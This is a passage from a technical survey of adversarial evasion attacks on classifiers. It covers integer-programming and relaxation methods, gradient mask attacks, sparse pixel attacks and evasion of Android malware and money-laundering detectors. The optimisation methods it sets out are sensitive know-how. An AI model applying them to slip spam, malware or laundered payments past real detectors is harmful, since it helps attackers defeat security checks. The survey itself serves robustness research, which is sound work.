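A support vector machine with a curved decision boundary appeared to be the most robust of the original classifiers. But the MILP could not handle it or the neural network in the comparison, so Kantchelian and colleagues attacked both with heuristics. These may have missed smaller changes that would also have worked, which would make the two classifiers look more robust than they are. The finding that tree ensembles were easy to evade is more reliable because it is based on actual attacks.

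Kantchelian and colleagues then trained a hardened boosted model by adding adversarial images to its training data. It had 1,000 trees of depth six and an error rate of 0.20 percent. The solver had not finished on this model after a day on a six-core processor. They instead gave the solver a quickly found attack as a starting point and recorded the best attack after an hour.

By this measure, evading the hardened model required changing more pixels than evading any other classifier. But these distances are upper bounds, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the solver's failure to find the best attacks. Under the other three distance measures, the hardened model was clearly less robust than the original boosted model.

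The time that the MILP needs therefore depends heavily on how the model was trained as well as on its size.

### Binarized neural networks

A binarized neural network suits integer programming because each of its hidden units has only two possible outputs. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) attacks networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. Each hidden unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Small changes to the input usually leave every hidden unit's output the same, so the network's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient attacks must use a smoother approximation of the network, which can behave very differently from the original.

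The MILP has one binary variable h for each hidden unit, with h = 1 if the unit outputs 1. Let s be the unit's weighted sum, and let L and U be lower and upper limits on s. Two constraints connect h to s:

s ≤ U·h and s ≥ L·(1 − h).

If h = 0, the first constraint requires s ≤ 0, and the second only repeats the known lower limit. If h = 1, the second requires s ≥ 0, and the first has no effect. Optimization researchers call this a big-M encoding because it uses a large constant, often written M, to switch off a condition.

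Fractional values of h weaken these constraints. Suppose a unit adds up 100 outputs of −1 or 1, so that L = −100 and U = 100. If s = −50, the unit should be off. The relaxed constraints allow any h from 0 to 1/2, so the unit can count as half on in the next layer. These errors can accumulate across layers.

Khalil and colleagues tested networks with two to five hidden layers and 100 to 500 units per layer, using 100 images of digits and 100 of clothing. Their attacker could change every pixel, but each by at most a small amount ε on a scale from 0 to 1. To also limit how many pixels change, one could give each pixel a binary variable that is 1 if the pixel may change, and cap the sum of these variables.

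With ε = 0.01, the solver took an average of 27 seconds to find the optimal attack on a network with two layers of 100 units, and 777 seconds on a network with two layers of 200 units. Doubling the number of binary variables from 200 to 400 increased the average time almost 29-fold. For larger values of ε, most runs reached the 30-minute time limit. Khalil and colleagues attribute this largely to the weak linear relaxation.

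They therefore propose a faster heuristic, IProp, which works backwards through the network:

1. Choose outputs for the last hidden layer that favour the wrong label.
2. Find outputs for the layer before it that produce as many of these as possible, and repeat until the first hidden layer.
3. Find a permitted change to the image that produces as many of the desired first-layer outputs as possible.
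4. Run the altered image through the network and keep the change if it improves the attack.

Each step backwards requires a separate MILP, but it covers only one layer, and the solver usually finishes within a few seconds. A naive version would often target outputs that no small change to the image can produce, so IProp tries to change only a few randomly chosen units of the last hidden layer in each round. If several solutions for an earlier layer are equally good, it picks the one closest to the layer's current outputs.

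On small networks, IProp succeeded almost as often as the full MILP. It also outperformed a repeated gradient attack on nearly every network. The gradient attack largely stopped improving after about 30 seconds, while IProp kept finding stronger attacks. Starting IProp from the result of a five-second gradient attack could raise its success rate.

IProp checks every attack on the real network, so the attacks it finds are genuine. But solving each layer exactly does not make the whole search exact, because the layer before may be unable to produce the values chosen for the next one. So if IProp finds no attack, we cannot conclude that the network is robust.

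### Two encodings of a ReLU unit

Most modern neural networks use units whose outputs can vary continuously. A common example is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes y = max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. One can write it as an OR of two linear cases:

(y = 0 AND z ≤ 0) OR (y = z AND z ≥ 0).

With a binary variable h that is 1 when the unit is on, and limits L ≤ z ≤ U, the big-M encoding is

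- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ z − L(1 − h)
- y ≤ U·h

This is exact when h is 0 or 1. For fractional h, its looseness depends on the unit and on the limits L and U.

The unit y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes x₁ AND x₂ when its inputs are binary. For inputs between 0 and 1, x₁ + x₂ − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, so the big-M constraints are y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − h and y ≤ h, where h is a binary variable. At the input (1, 0), the correct output is 0, but relaxing h to allow fractional values permits y = 1/2 when h = 1/2. Looser limits of −10 and 10 would permit y = 5.

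For this unit, the convex hull of the two cases adds the constraints y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂. At (1, 0), the output must be 0 because y ≤ x₂, even if h is fractional.

The hull is tighter but much larger. For a unit with m inputs, it requires either about m extra variables or up to 2ᵐ constraints. If each of the 50 units in a first layer receives all 784 pixels of an image, the hulls need either about 39,200 extra variables in total or up to 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) constraints per unit. A solver that uses hulls may solve fewer subproblems but take longer on each.

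One compromise is to divide each unit's inputs into groups, add up the weighted inputs within each group, and take the hull over these sums. Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues (2021) prove in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* that a single group is equivalent to the big-M encoding and that one group per input gives the full hull. They sort the inputs by weight and group those with similar weights, because one large weight can hide the effect of the smaller ones in its group.

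They tested this on 100 images per data set, using networks with two hidden layers and limiting the sum of all pixel changes. This limit favours attacks that change few pixels but does not cap the number of pixels changed. The table shows how many problems the solver finished within an hour and, in brackets, its average time on the problems it finished with all three encodings.

| Images and units per layer | Limit | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
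|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 50 | 10 | 97 (432 s) | 98 (270 s) | 98 (398 s) |
| Digits, 100 | 5 | 38 (1,587 s) | 59 (588 s) | 48 (1,085 s) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 100 | 5 | 62 (1,982 s) | 69 (1,083 s) | 85 (753 s) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 100 | 10 | 23 (2,319 s) | 28 (1,320 s) | 34 (1,318 s) |

Using a few groups helped in every case, but the best number varied. In the third test, performance began to decline at about seven groups. The advantage was larger when Tsay and colleagues searched for the smallest total change that would fool the network. For the digit network with 50 units per layer, the solver finished 93 problems with two groups and 52 with big-M.

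Better limits on z also help. Simple interval arithmetic assumes that all inputs to a unit can take their worst values at once, which may be impossible if the inputs depend on one another. Tsay and colleagues found tighter limits by solving small linear programs, which greatly improved all the encodings. The programs within a layer are independent, so they can be solved in parallel.

A defender who only needs a lower bound can skip the branching and solve the relaxed program once. For a single ReLU unit with L < 0 < U, eliminating h from the big-M encoding gives

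max(0, z) ≤ y ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L).

This is the tightest convex relaxation that uses only z and not the individual inputs. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds this relaxation can give. With distance measured as the largest change to any pixel, the closest attacks found were consistently 1.5 to 5 times farther away than the lower bounds.

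Either weak attacks or loose bounds could cause this gap. In Marro and Lombardi's tests on small networks, quick attacks came close to the minimum, so loose bounds are probably the main cause. Salman and colleagues conclude that solving this relaxation more accurately will not help much. Substantially better bounds require a relaxation that considers several inputs or units together.

### From separate clauses to the full disjunction

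The choice of which conditions to consider together also arises for logical formulas. *Disjunctive programming and a hierarchy of relaxations for discrete optimization problems* (Balas, 1985) describes a series of relaxations from CNF to DNF. The CNF relaxation is the intersection of the convex hulls of the individual clauses, while the DNF relaxation is the convex hull of the union of all the terms.

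In the four-feature example, the CNF for evasion is

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₁ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₃).

For features between 0 and 1, the hull of the first clause is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. The other two clauses give x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1. Adding all three inequalities gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3, so an attack needs at least 3/2 flips. The fractional solution (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0) achieves this bound, because the left side of each clause's inequality is exactly 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

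The DNF has the terms (x₁ AND x₂), (x₁ AND x₃) and (x₂ AND x₃). Its hull consists of weighted averages of points that satisfy one of these terms. If the three terms have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, which add up to 1, then

- x₁ ≥ w₁ + w₂
- x₂ ≥ w₁ + w₃
- x₃ ≥ w₂ + w₃

Adding these gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) = 2. The solution (1, 1, 0, 0), with all the weight on the first term, achieves this bound and is a real attack.

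| Relaxation | An optimal solution | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Tree MILP with fractional variables | (2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) | 4/3 |
| One hull per CNF clause | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0) | 3/2 |
| One hull for the whole DNF | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |

For binary features, minimizing the number of flips over the DNF hull always gives the true minimum. The number of flips is a linear function, so it reaches its minimum over the hull at a corner. Every corner satisfies one of the terms, so it is a real attack.

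Some solutions with the same objective value of 2, such as (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0), are not corners and do not correspond to any set of flips. Finding an actual attack requires a solver that returns a corner, such as one based on the simplex method.

The relaxation for the DNF hull is a single linear program, but it needs a copy of every feature variable for each term. This is easy with three terms but impossible with the trillion regions that ten 16-leaf trees can have. Most of the exponential work is therefore in constructing the program.

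### When combining clauses helps

All three bounds in the example round up to 2, so the choice of relaxation makes no practical difference there. In other problems, the bounds can differ much more. Suppose a spam filter flags any email that contains at least two of 20 suspicious words. A spammer whose email contains all 20 must delete 19. The CNF has 190 clauses, one for each pair of words, and each requires the spammer to delete at least one word of the pair. The relaxation of the CNF allows the spammer to delete half of every word, so it gives a lower bound of only 10.

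The DNF needs only 20 terms, one for each word the spammer could keep. Its hull, the tightest relaxation, is therefore also small, and it gives the correct bound of 19.

For the earlier filter with 20 separate two-word rules, the CNF relaxation already gives the correct bound of 20, so expanding the formula into its million or more DNF terms would not improve it. Combining clauses can therefore improve the bound a lot, but only when the clauses share features.

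The CNF relaxation also leads to an attack. If every clause is an OR of two flips, at least one flip in each clause has a value of 1/2 or more. Making every flip with such a value therefore satisfies all the clauses, and the number of flips is at most twice the lower bound. In the example with 20 suspicious words, this deletes all 20, one more than necessary. The guarantee does not hold for clauses with negation, where one flip can undo the effect of another.

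Combining only some of the clauses in a CNF formula gives a form between CNF and DNF. *Recent Developments in Disjunctive Programming* (Balas, 2017) describes the basic step, which merges two groups of alternatives by listing every combination of one alternative from each. A basic step never makes the relaxation looser, and a formula with t clauses reaches DNF after t − 1 steps.

The four-feature example needs two basic steps. The first merges (x₁ OR x₂) and (x₁ OR x₃) into x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃). The bound remains 3/2 after this step, because the point (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) satisfies x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 and lies halfway between 100 and 011, which both satisfy the merged condition. The second step adds the last clause and raises the bound to 2.

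Balas shows that a step fails to tighten the relaxation exactly when every corner of the intersection of the two hulls is already a corner of one of the combinations. This condition is generally impractical to check, and it does not measure how much a useful step would tighten the relaxation.

In *Pseudo basic steps*, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios (2025) estimate the gain by dividing the objective among the clauses. In the example, each clause counts flipping either of its two features as 1/2, and these shares add up to the full objective. The minimum for satisfying each clause alone is 1/2, for a total of 3/2. The minimum for satisfying the first two together is 1, the same as for satisfying them separately, so this calculation shows no gain from merging them. The minimum for all three together is 2, which guarantees a gain of 1/2.

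Despite these benefits, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios note that the major solvers do not offer basic steps as an operation. Each step can introduce new variables, and adding variables during branch and bound makes most solvers much less efficient. Their own method produced considerably better bounds than leading commercial solvers on clustering problems, but they did not test it on adversarial attacks.

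Pal and Li (2026) examine the same choice between CNF and DNF in *DisjunctiveNet*, which adds a final layer to a neural network to make its predictions satisfy given rules. The layer moves each prediction to a nearby permitted value. The CNF relaxation grows linearly with the number of rules that apply to an input. The DNF relaxation can grow exponentially, but it guarantees that the final prediction satisfies every rule if the rules are consistent and the solver returns a corner of the relaxed feasible region.

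Pal and Li record the distance from the network's prediction within each permitted interval before taking the convex hull, a detail that also matters for attacks on features with many values. Suppose the rules permit values from 0 to 3 and from 7 to 10, and the network predicts 4.5. The hull of the permitted values is the whole range from 0 to 10, so a simple relaxation would leave the prediction unchanged. With the distance recorded in each interval, the smallest possible distance is 1.5, and the method returns 3. An attacker who measures the size of numerical changes would need to include the distance in each region in the same way.

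In a simulated cooling-control problem with up to seven rules, the DNF version satisfied every rule. It took 28.6 milliseconds per prediction, versus 25.0 for CNF, and its linear programs averaged about 44 variables, versus 38. The DNF stayed far below its maximum size because many combinations of rules were impossible or did not apply. Expanding only some of the rules achieved most of the improvement. These results do not show how large the DNF would be for a trained tree ensemble, where far more conditions can interact. Pal and Li expanded the rules in a fixed order, and how to choose the best order is still open.

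## Replacing the yes-or-no choice with a continuous mask

Integer programs become slow to solve on large neural networks, so most attacks on these networks use gradients instead. The attacker represents the choice of features as a mask with one entry per feature, set to 1 to flip the feature or 0 to leave it unchanged. The attacker then lets each entry take any value between 0 and 1, improves the mask in small steps, and converts each entry back to 0 or 1.

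### Two meanings of a half-flipped feature

A mask entry of 1/2 can mean two things. The attacker may give the classifier a fractional input, with the feature halfway between its old and new values. Or the attacker may flip the feature with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and average the classifier's output over the resulting random subsets. This average is the multilinear extension, which *Submodular Functions* (2009) defines as the only function that agrees with the original on every mask of 0s and 1s and is linear in each entry when the others are fixed.

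For a linear classifier the two meanings give the same result, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For a nonlinear classifier they can differ a lot. The network that encoded vertex cover on a triangle has the score

f(x) = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) + max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₃) + max(0, 1 − x₂ − x₃),

and the attacker evades it when f reaches 0. Setting all three features to 1/2 makes every term 0, so the fractional input evades the network with only one and a half flips. With random flips, each edge stays uncovered with probability 1/4, so the average score is 3/4. The smallest real attack needs two flips.

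The score of a fractional input can also depend on details of the network that don't affect the scores of binary inputs. Replacing each max(0, 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ) with (1 − xᵤ)(1 − xᵥ) leaves the score of every binary input unchanged, but when every coordinate is 1/2, the score becomes 3/4 instead of 0. The multilinear extension is 3/4 at that point for both networks because it depends only on their outputs for binary inputs.

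With fractional inputs, a decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a tree that tests whether a feature is above 0.5 sends 0.6 and 0.9 to the same leaf. The multilinear extension works well for trees because its average over subsets can be computed exactly. If no path tests a feature twice, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, so a single pass through the leaves gives the average for the whole ensemble. Neural networks have no such shortcut, and averaging over all 2ⁿ subsets is infeasible for large n. Attacks on networks therefore usually use fractional inputs despite the distortion, since one forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for every feature.

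### Gradient steps, projection and a final check

Most mask attacks follow the same procedure:

1. Compute the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the mask, and move the mask a small step in the direction that improves the objective.
2. Project the mask onto the budget k, which means replacing it with the nearest mask whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most k. Repeat both steps many times.
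3. Round the mask to one or more sets of at most k flips.
4. Run the real classifier on each set and keep the best one.

To project a mask that exceeds the budget, the attacker subtracts the same amount from every entry, then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. For example, the mask (0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3) adds up to 2.6. With a budget of 2, subtracting 0.15 from each entry gives (0.75, 0.65, 0.45, 0.15).

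*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to networks that detect money laundering in payment records. The attacker may redirect a limited number of payments to other accounts. The mask holds the probability of redirecting each payment, and a second set of numbers gives the probability of each possible new recipient. During the search, the network receives a fractional graph in which each payment is divided among its possible recipients. Heijmans and colleagues also replace the network's minimum and maximum operations with smooth approximations. After the search, they sample several graphs in which each payment has a single recipient and the number of redirected payments stays within the limit. They run the network with its original operations on each graph and keep the one that harms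 detection most.

The full relaxation needs a number for every combination of payment and recipient, which comes to 100 billion numbers for a million payments among 100,000 accounts. Heijmans and colleagues therefore optimize a small random block of payments and recipients at a time. Once at least half the redirection probabilities in the block are above zero, they keep the half with the largest values and replace the rest with new candidates. This saves a lot of memory but may miss a payment that is useful only in combination with others.

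### The four-feature example

In the four-feature example, feature 4 is worth 1 point and any two of the other three features are worth 3. Adding up the leaf values, each weighted by the probability of reaching it, gives the expected number of points:

F(p) = p₄ + 3(p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃).

The derivative for feature 4 is always 1. For feature 1 it is 3(p₂ + p₃ − 2p₂p₃), and features 2 and 3 have matching formulas. When every p is 0, these three derivatives are all 0. An attack that starts from the unchanged input therefore makes the same mistake as the sorting rule. It raises p₄ to 1 and stops there with 1 point, even if the budget allows four flips.

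When the first three entries are 1/2, their derivatives are 3/2, which is now larger than the derivative for feature 4. If the budget is two and every entry starts at 1/2, repeated steps and projections move weight away from feature 4 until the mask reaches (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0), where the expected number of points is 20/9. The search can stall here because the three entries are tied. Any small disturbance breaks the tie and moves the mask towards a pair such as (1, 1, 0, 0), which scores the full 3 points. Random starting values therefore help even in a problem this small.

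The projection limits only the average number of flips, as *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) notes for two earlier attacks on graphs. For example, suppose the budget is one and the attacker maximizes the probability of evasion instead of the expected points. The best mask is p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 1/3, which evades the classifier with probability 7/27, or about 26 percent, even though no single flip can evade it.

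| Flips in a random draw | Probability | Evades? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/27 | no |
| 1 | 12/27 | no |
| 2 | 6/27 | yes |
| 3 | 1/27 | yes |

A draw contains one flip on average, but every successful draw contains two or three. If the attacker discards draws that exceed the budget, the probability of success falls from 26 percent to zero. Larger budgets have the same problem. If a mask spreads a budget of 100 thinly over many features, nearly half of all independent draws contain more than 100 flips.

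### When to round

An attacker could avoid fractional inputs by rounding after every step, but this can erase the step's progress. *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a possible graph link whose entry starts at 0. A gradient step raises it to 0.2, rounding returns it to 0, and the next step starts from the same place. Projection onto the budget avoids this problem because it leaves the entries fractional.

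The attacker adds fake accounts to a network's training graph and later asks for their deletion, so that the procedure for removing their influence damages the model. The attacker must choose each fake account's links. For each possible link, the method stores an unrestricted number u and uses the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) as the mask entry, so small updates to u can accumulate. After the last update, it keeps the largest entries for each account, up to that account's budget (five links in the experiments), and sets the rest to 0.

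Ignoring the budget until the end can also lead the attacker to choose the wrong features. In the four-feature example, suppose the attacker starts every entry at 1/2 and takes many small steps without a budget. All four entries rise towards 1. The entries for features 1 to 3 are larger at first, but their derivatives shrink as they approach 1, and the entry for feature 4 overtakes them at about 0.88. An attacker who stops after that and keeps the two largest entries gets feature 4 and one other feature, a pair that fails.

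Sampling makes the result depend less on the exact ranking of the features. The mask (0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7) adds up to two, and its top two entries again include feature 4. But a random draw has a 9.75 percent chance of flipping exactly two of the first three features and leaving feature 4 unchanged, so twenty draws find a valid attack about 87 percent of the time. This takes twenty runs of the classifier instead of one.

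Rounding loses nothing in some problems. If the attacker's gain is submodular, meaning that a flip never helps more after other flips, then under a budget on the number of flips the best fractional mask is no better than the best set of flips. Pipage rounding takes two fractional entries and shifts weight from one to the other until one of them reaches 0 or 1. Because the gain is submodular, shifting in at least one of the two directions does not reduce the multilinear extension. For example, suppose either of two flips alone earns 3 points and making both also earns 3. The mask (1/2, 1/2) has an expected gain of 9/4, and shifting all the weight to either flip raises it to 3.

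In the four-feature example, the gain is not submodular, because the second flip helps only after the first. The mask (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) has an average gain of 3/4 of a point, but shifting all its weight to either feature reduces the gain to zero. Rounding can also be slow. *Fast Sampling for Linear Inverse Problems of Vectors and Tensors* (2023) estimates that pipage rounding takes about n² function calls, which would be 100 million for 10,000 features. *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (2026) uses a newer rounding method that makes no random draws and loses no value, but the computation it requires doubles with each additional fractional entry.

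### Gumbel-softmax sampling

The attacker can also draw random subsets during the search, which keeps it closer to real attacks. The difficulty is that a yes-or-no draw has no useful gradient, since a slight change in its probability usually leaves the result the same. Gumbel-softmax sampling replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. For a mask entry p, it computes

z = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log(p/(1 − p)) + g₁ − g₀)/τ)),

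where g₁ and g₀ are independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution and τ is a positive number called the temperature.

Suppose p = 0.2, so log(p/(1 − p)) is about −1.39. If the noise g₁ − g₀ is 2, the total is 0.61, which gives z = 0.65 with τ = 1 and z = 0.998 with τ = 0.1. The noise exceeds 1.39 in 20 percent of draws, so z is above 1/2 exactly as often as a yes-or-no draw would flip the feature. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) proves the corresponding result for choices among any number of options and shows that the soft samples become hard choices as the temperature τ approaches zero.

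A low temperature makes the inputs more realistic but the gradients less informative, because once z is almost 0 or 1, a small change in p hardly moves it. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes this problem for text. There, the mask gives each position a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and the network receives a weighted mixture of word vectors. When nearly all the probability is on one word, the derivatives are close to zero. An earlier text attack, GBDA, uses Gumbel-softmax samples to search for replacement words.

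A "straight-through" version runs the network on hard choices but computes the gradient as if they were soft. *A Boltzmann-machine-enhanced Transformer For DNA Sequence Classification* (2026) proposes it for the later stages of training a network with yes-or-no connections. The paper notes that Gumbel-softmax gradients are biased (wrong on average) but vary little from sample to sample.

The multilinear extension provides an unbiased alternative. Its derivative for feature j is the average difference between the classifier's output with j flipped and with j unflipped. An attacker can estimate this from outputs alone, even for decision trees. But with 10,000 features, each sampled subset requires 10,001 runs of the classifier, whereas a soft sample needs one forward and one backward pass.

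### Binary malware detectors

In 2018, researchers studying malware detectors ran an ordinary gradient attack as if the binary features were continuous, then rounded them either at a fixed threshold or at random. Training on the resulting examples made detectors harder to attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) shows that this kind of rounding can make an attack look much weaker than it is.

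Their alternative, prioritized rounding, sorts the features by how far the fractional attack moved them. It flips them one at a time in that order, runs the detector after each flip, and stops as soon as the program passes. In the four-feature example, where the mask is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0), rounding at 1/2 flips three features, while prioritized rounding stops after two.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested the rounding methods on Android apps with 10,000 binary features. The table gives the percentage of malicious apps that evaded detection when the number of changes was unlimited, first for prioritized rounding and then for the better of the two older methods.

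| Detector | σ-zero attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 100 / 95 | 100 / 49 |
| Trained on randomly rounded attacks | 86 / 79 | 68 / 26 |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 93 / 81 | 65 / 37 |
| PAD-SMA (mixture plus a second detector) | 80 / 70 | 37 / 8 |

The σ-zero attack is designed to change few features, so its fractional solution is close to a binary one. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes Euclidean distance and often makes many small changes, most of which disappear when rounded at a threshold.

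Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also developed σ-binary, an attack designed for binary features. It replaces the count of changed features with a smooth approximation, the sum of δ²/(δ² + σ) over all features, where δ is the change to a feature and σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.01 counts as about 0.09 of a feature and a change of 0.1 counts as about 0.91. This favors concentrating the changes on a few features. After each gradient step, the attack rounds and tests a copy but continues from the unrounded version, so it can check real attacks throughout the search without losing small updates.

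Several defences that add a second detector to catch altered programs failed for more than 90 percent of apps when the attacker changed fewer than ten features, and for all apps when the attacker could change up to 20. PAD-SMA had remained more than 83 percent accurate in earlier tests with 15 gradient attacks and no limit on changes. But against σ-binary, 36 percent of malicious apps evaded it with fewer than ten changes, 90 percent with up to 50, and 95 percent with no limit. Like most such tests, these changed feature vectors, not working apps.

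### A budget on squared changes

Another relaxation replaces the number of flips with the sum of squared changes, which is the squared Frobenius norm of the changes when the features form a matrix. Flipping a binary feature changes it by 1 or −1, so each flip adds 1 to the sum, and a limit of four flips becomes a limit of 4 on the sum. The relaxed attacker can also change 400 features by 0.1 each, which no real attacker could do because the features are binary.

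*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* combines this budget with a linear version of the network, and the resulting problem can be solved exactly with a formula. The best attack changes the features of every node in the same direction, which depends only on the network's weights. The size of the change at each node is proportional to the square root of its number of links, counting one link to itself. Multiplying the two factors gives every feature of every node a score, and the attacker flips the features with the highest scores until the budget runs out. The method needs no gradients and ran up to about 70 times as fast as Nettack, a standard attack on graphs.

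The relaxed optimum can be smaller than the damage to the real network, although the paper states that it is an upper limit. The paper argues that the network's nonlinear units, which replace negative values with zero, never enlarge the difference between two inputs. This is true of each unit, but it does not justify multiplying the layers' weights together first. For example, a network might have a single feature x, two hidden units max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them. Changing x from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1. In the linear version, the hidden units are x and −x, which always add up to 0, so the predicted damage is zero. Multiplying the separate norms of the layers would give a valid upper limit, though often a much looser one.

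### Attacks on a few pixels

Sparse image attacks change a limited number of pixels but can give each one any colour, so they need both a mask and new pixel values. As *SegPAR* (2026) explains, sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD) stores the two separately. It updates a continuous score for each pixel location and keeps the k locations with the highest scores. An earlier method, PGD₀, projects the changes directly onto the pixel budget and tends to get stuck in local optima.

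*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares these attacks with several others, giving each 10,000 steps or queries. The table shows the percentage of test images that a network still classified correctly after the attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. For sPGD, the table shows the better of two versions.

| Network | Pixel budget | PGD₀ | σ-zero | sPGD | Sparse-RS | GRS |
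|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 of 1,024 | 23.5 | 26.7 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT robust to small changes | 20 of 1,024 | 23.4 | 28.3 | 9.7 | 16.3 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD | 20 of 1,024 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 58.0 |
| Larger photographs, ordinary training | 50 of 50,176 | 48.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Larger photographs, XCiT robust to small changes | 50 of 50,176 | 55.1 | 37.2 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 26.4 |

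Sparse-RS uses no gradients. It swaps random pixels in and out of the set and keeps a swap only if the attacker's loss improves. GRS, the paper's own method, uses the gradient to suggest swaps but also keeps only those that improve the real loss. This matters for the network in the third row, which was trained against sPGD. A defender who tested it only with sPGD would conclude that it is about 80 percent accurate under attack, but Sparse-RS and GRS reduce its accuracy to about 60 percent with the same pixel budget.

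A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a sparse attack may make a large one, such as turning a black pixel white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well the gradient predicted the effect of adding a single pixel to an attack in progress. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks with robust training, and −0.21 to 0.04 on the larger photographs. For two networks, changing the gradient's top 0.1 percent of pixels moved the image further from a wrong label on average, although the gradient predicted it would move closer.

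The gradient is more reliable for other decisions. On four robust networks for the larger photographs, its ranking of which pixels to remove had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with their actual effects, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for its ranking of which to add. The sign of the gradient also helps to choose a new pixel's colour. GRS therefore follows the removal ranking closely and the addition ranking loosely. It adds Gumbel noise to the pixels' scores and selects several distinct pixels with the highest results. Unlike independent draws, this method never exceeds the pixel budget. When GRS accepted every suggested swap without checking the loss, 9 to 29 percent more of the test images survived the attack.

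On graphs, too, two changes together can have the opposite effect from what their separate gradients suggest. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the relaxation by keeping a collection of discrete sets of link changes, combining the best ones and altering them at random. This attack lowered accuracy by about 11 percent more on average than the best earlier attack. It also kept improving with more computation, whereas the gradient attack gained little from more steps or larger blocks. Part of the advantage may come from EvA's ability to minimize accuracy directly, since a gradient attack needs a smooth substitute.

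### Why a failed gradient search is not a certificate

The best possible mask would bound all real attacks, as the convex relaxations in the previous section do, but a gradient search guarantees only that no nearby mask is better. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) makes this distinction for an attack on graph links, where the set of permitted masks is convex but the objective need not be. In the four-feature example, a search that starts at zero ends with 1 point, while the best attack with a budget of three flips earns 4.

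Better optimization cannot remove this limitation in general. For the tree ensembles that encode 3-SAT, one pass through the leaves computes the multilinear extension and its gradient exactly. Without a budget, the extension's best value equals the best real attack's value, because an average over subsets cannot be better than the best subset. A gradient method that always found the best mask in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

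Using a convex extension instead works only for some classifiers. *Symmetry and approximability of submodular maximization problems* (2011) contrasts the multilinear extension with the Lovász extension, which uses one random threshold for all the entries and flips those above it. If the score is a submodular function of the flipped set, the Lovász extension is convex, and a solver can find the exact lowest score when there is no budget. Submodularity requires each flip to help the attacker at least as much after other flips as before them. Tree A fails this because once two of its features are on, turning on the third adds nothing.

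Replacing the classifier with a linear approximation also makes the problem convex, but the solution then applies to the approximation rather than the original classifier. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, derive several known attacks this way and give a condition under which the approximate problem has no solution. They also note that when the size of the change has a fixed limit, the solution may not change the label. The approximation can also rule out an attack that would work. At 0000, the linear approximation of the four-feature example is F(p) ≈ p₄, which never exceeds 1, so it implies that no number of flips can reach 3 points, although two flips are enough.

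If a relaxation is convex and keeps the real objective, gradient descent can give a bound on the original problem's best value. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, discuss an attacker who deletes or duplicates observations to push a statistical analysis towards a chosen result. An earlier version of the attack measures the distance from that result by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a convex function of the observations' weights. Gradient descent can therefore approach the best fractional weights, and no real attack can get closer to the chosen result than those weights do. Naveiro and colleagues use a different distance so that the attacker can target a single decision without specifying the whole result. That distance is not convex in general, and they describe their procedure of relaxing, optimizing and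 rounding the weights as a heuristic.

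## Greedy and local search

Greedy search changes whole features from the start, so the attacker needs neither a fractional mask nor a rounding step. The attacker tries every single-feature change, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats until the label changes. The search tests only a tiny share of the possible subsets. Flipping 10 of 784 binary pixels this way takes fewer than 7,840 runs of the classifier, while there are about 2 × 10²² sets of 10 pixels.

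### Greedy search and a deletion pass

In the four-feature example, an attacker who starts from 0000 and resolves ties in favour of the lowest number makes three flips:

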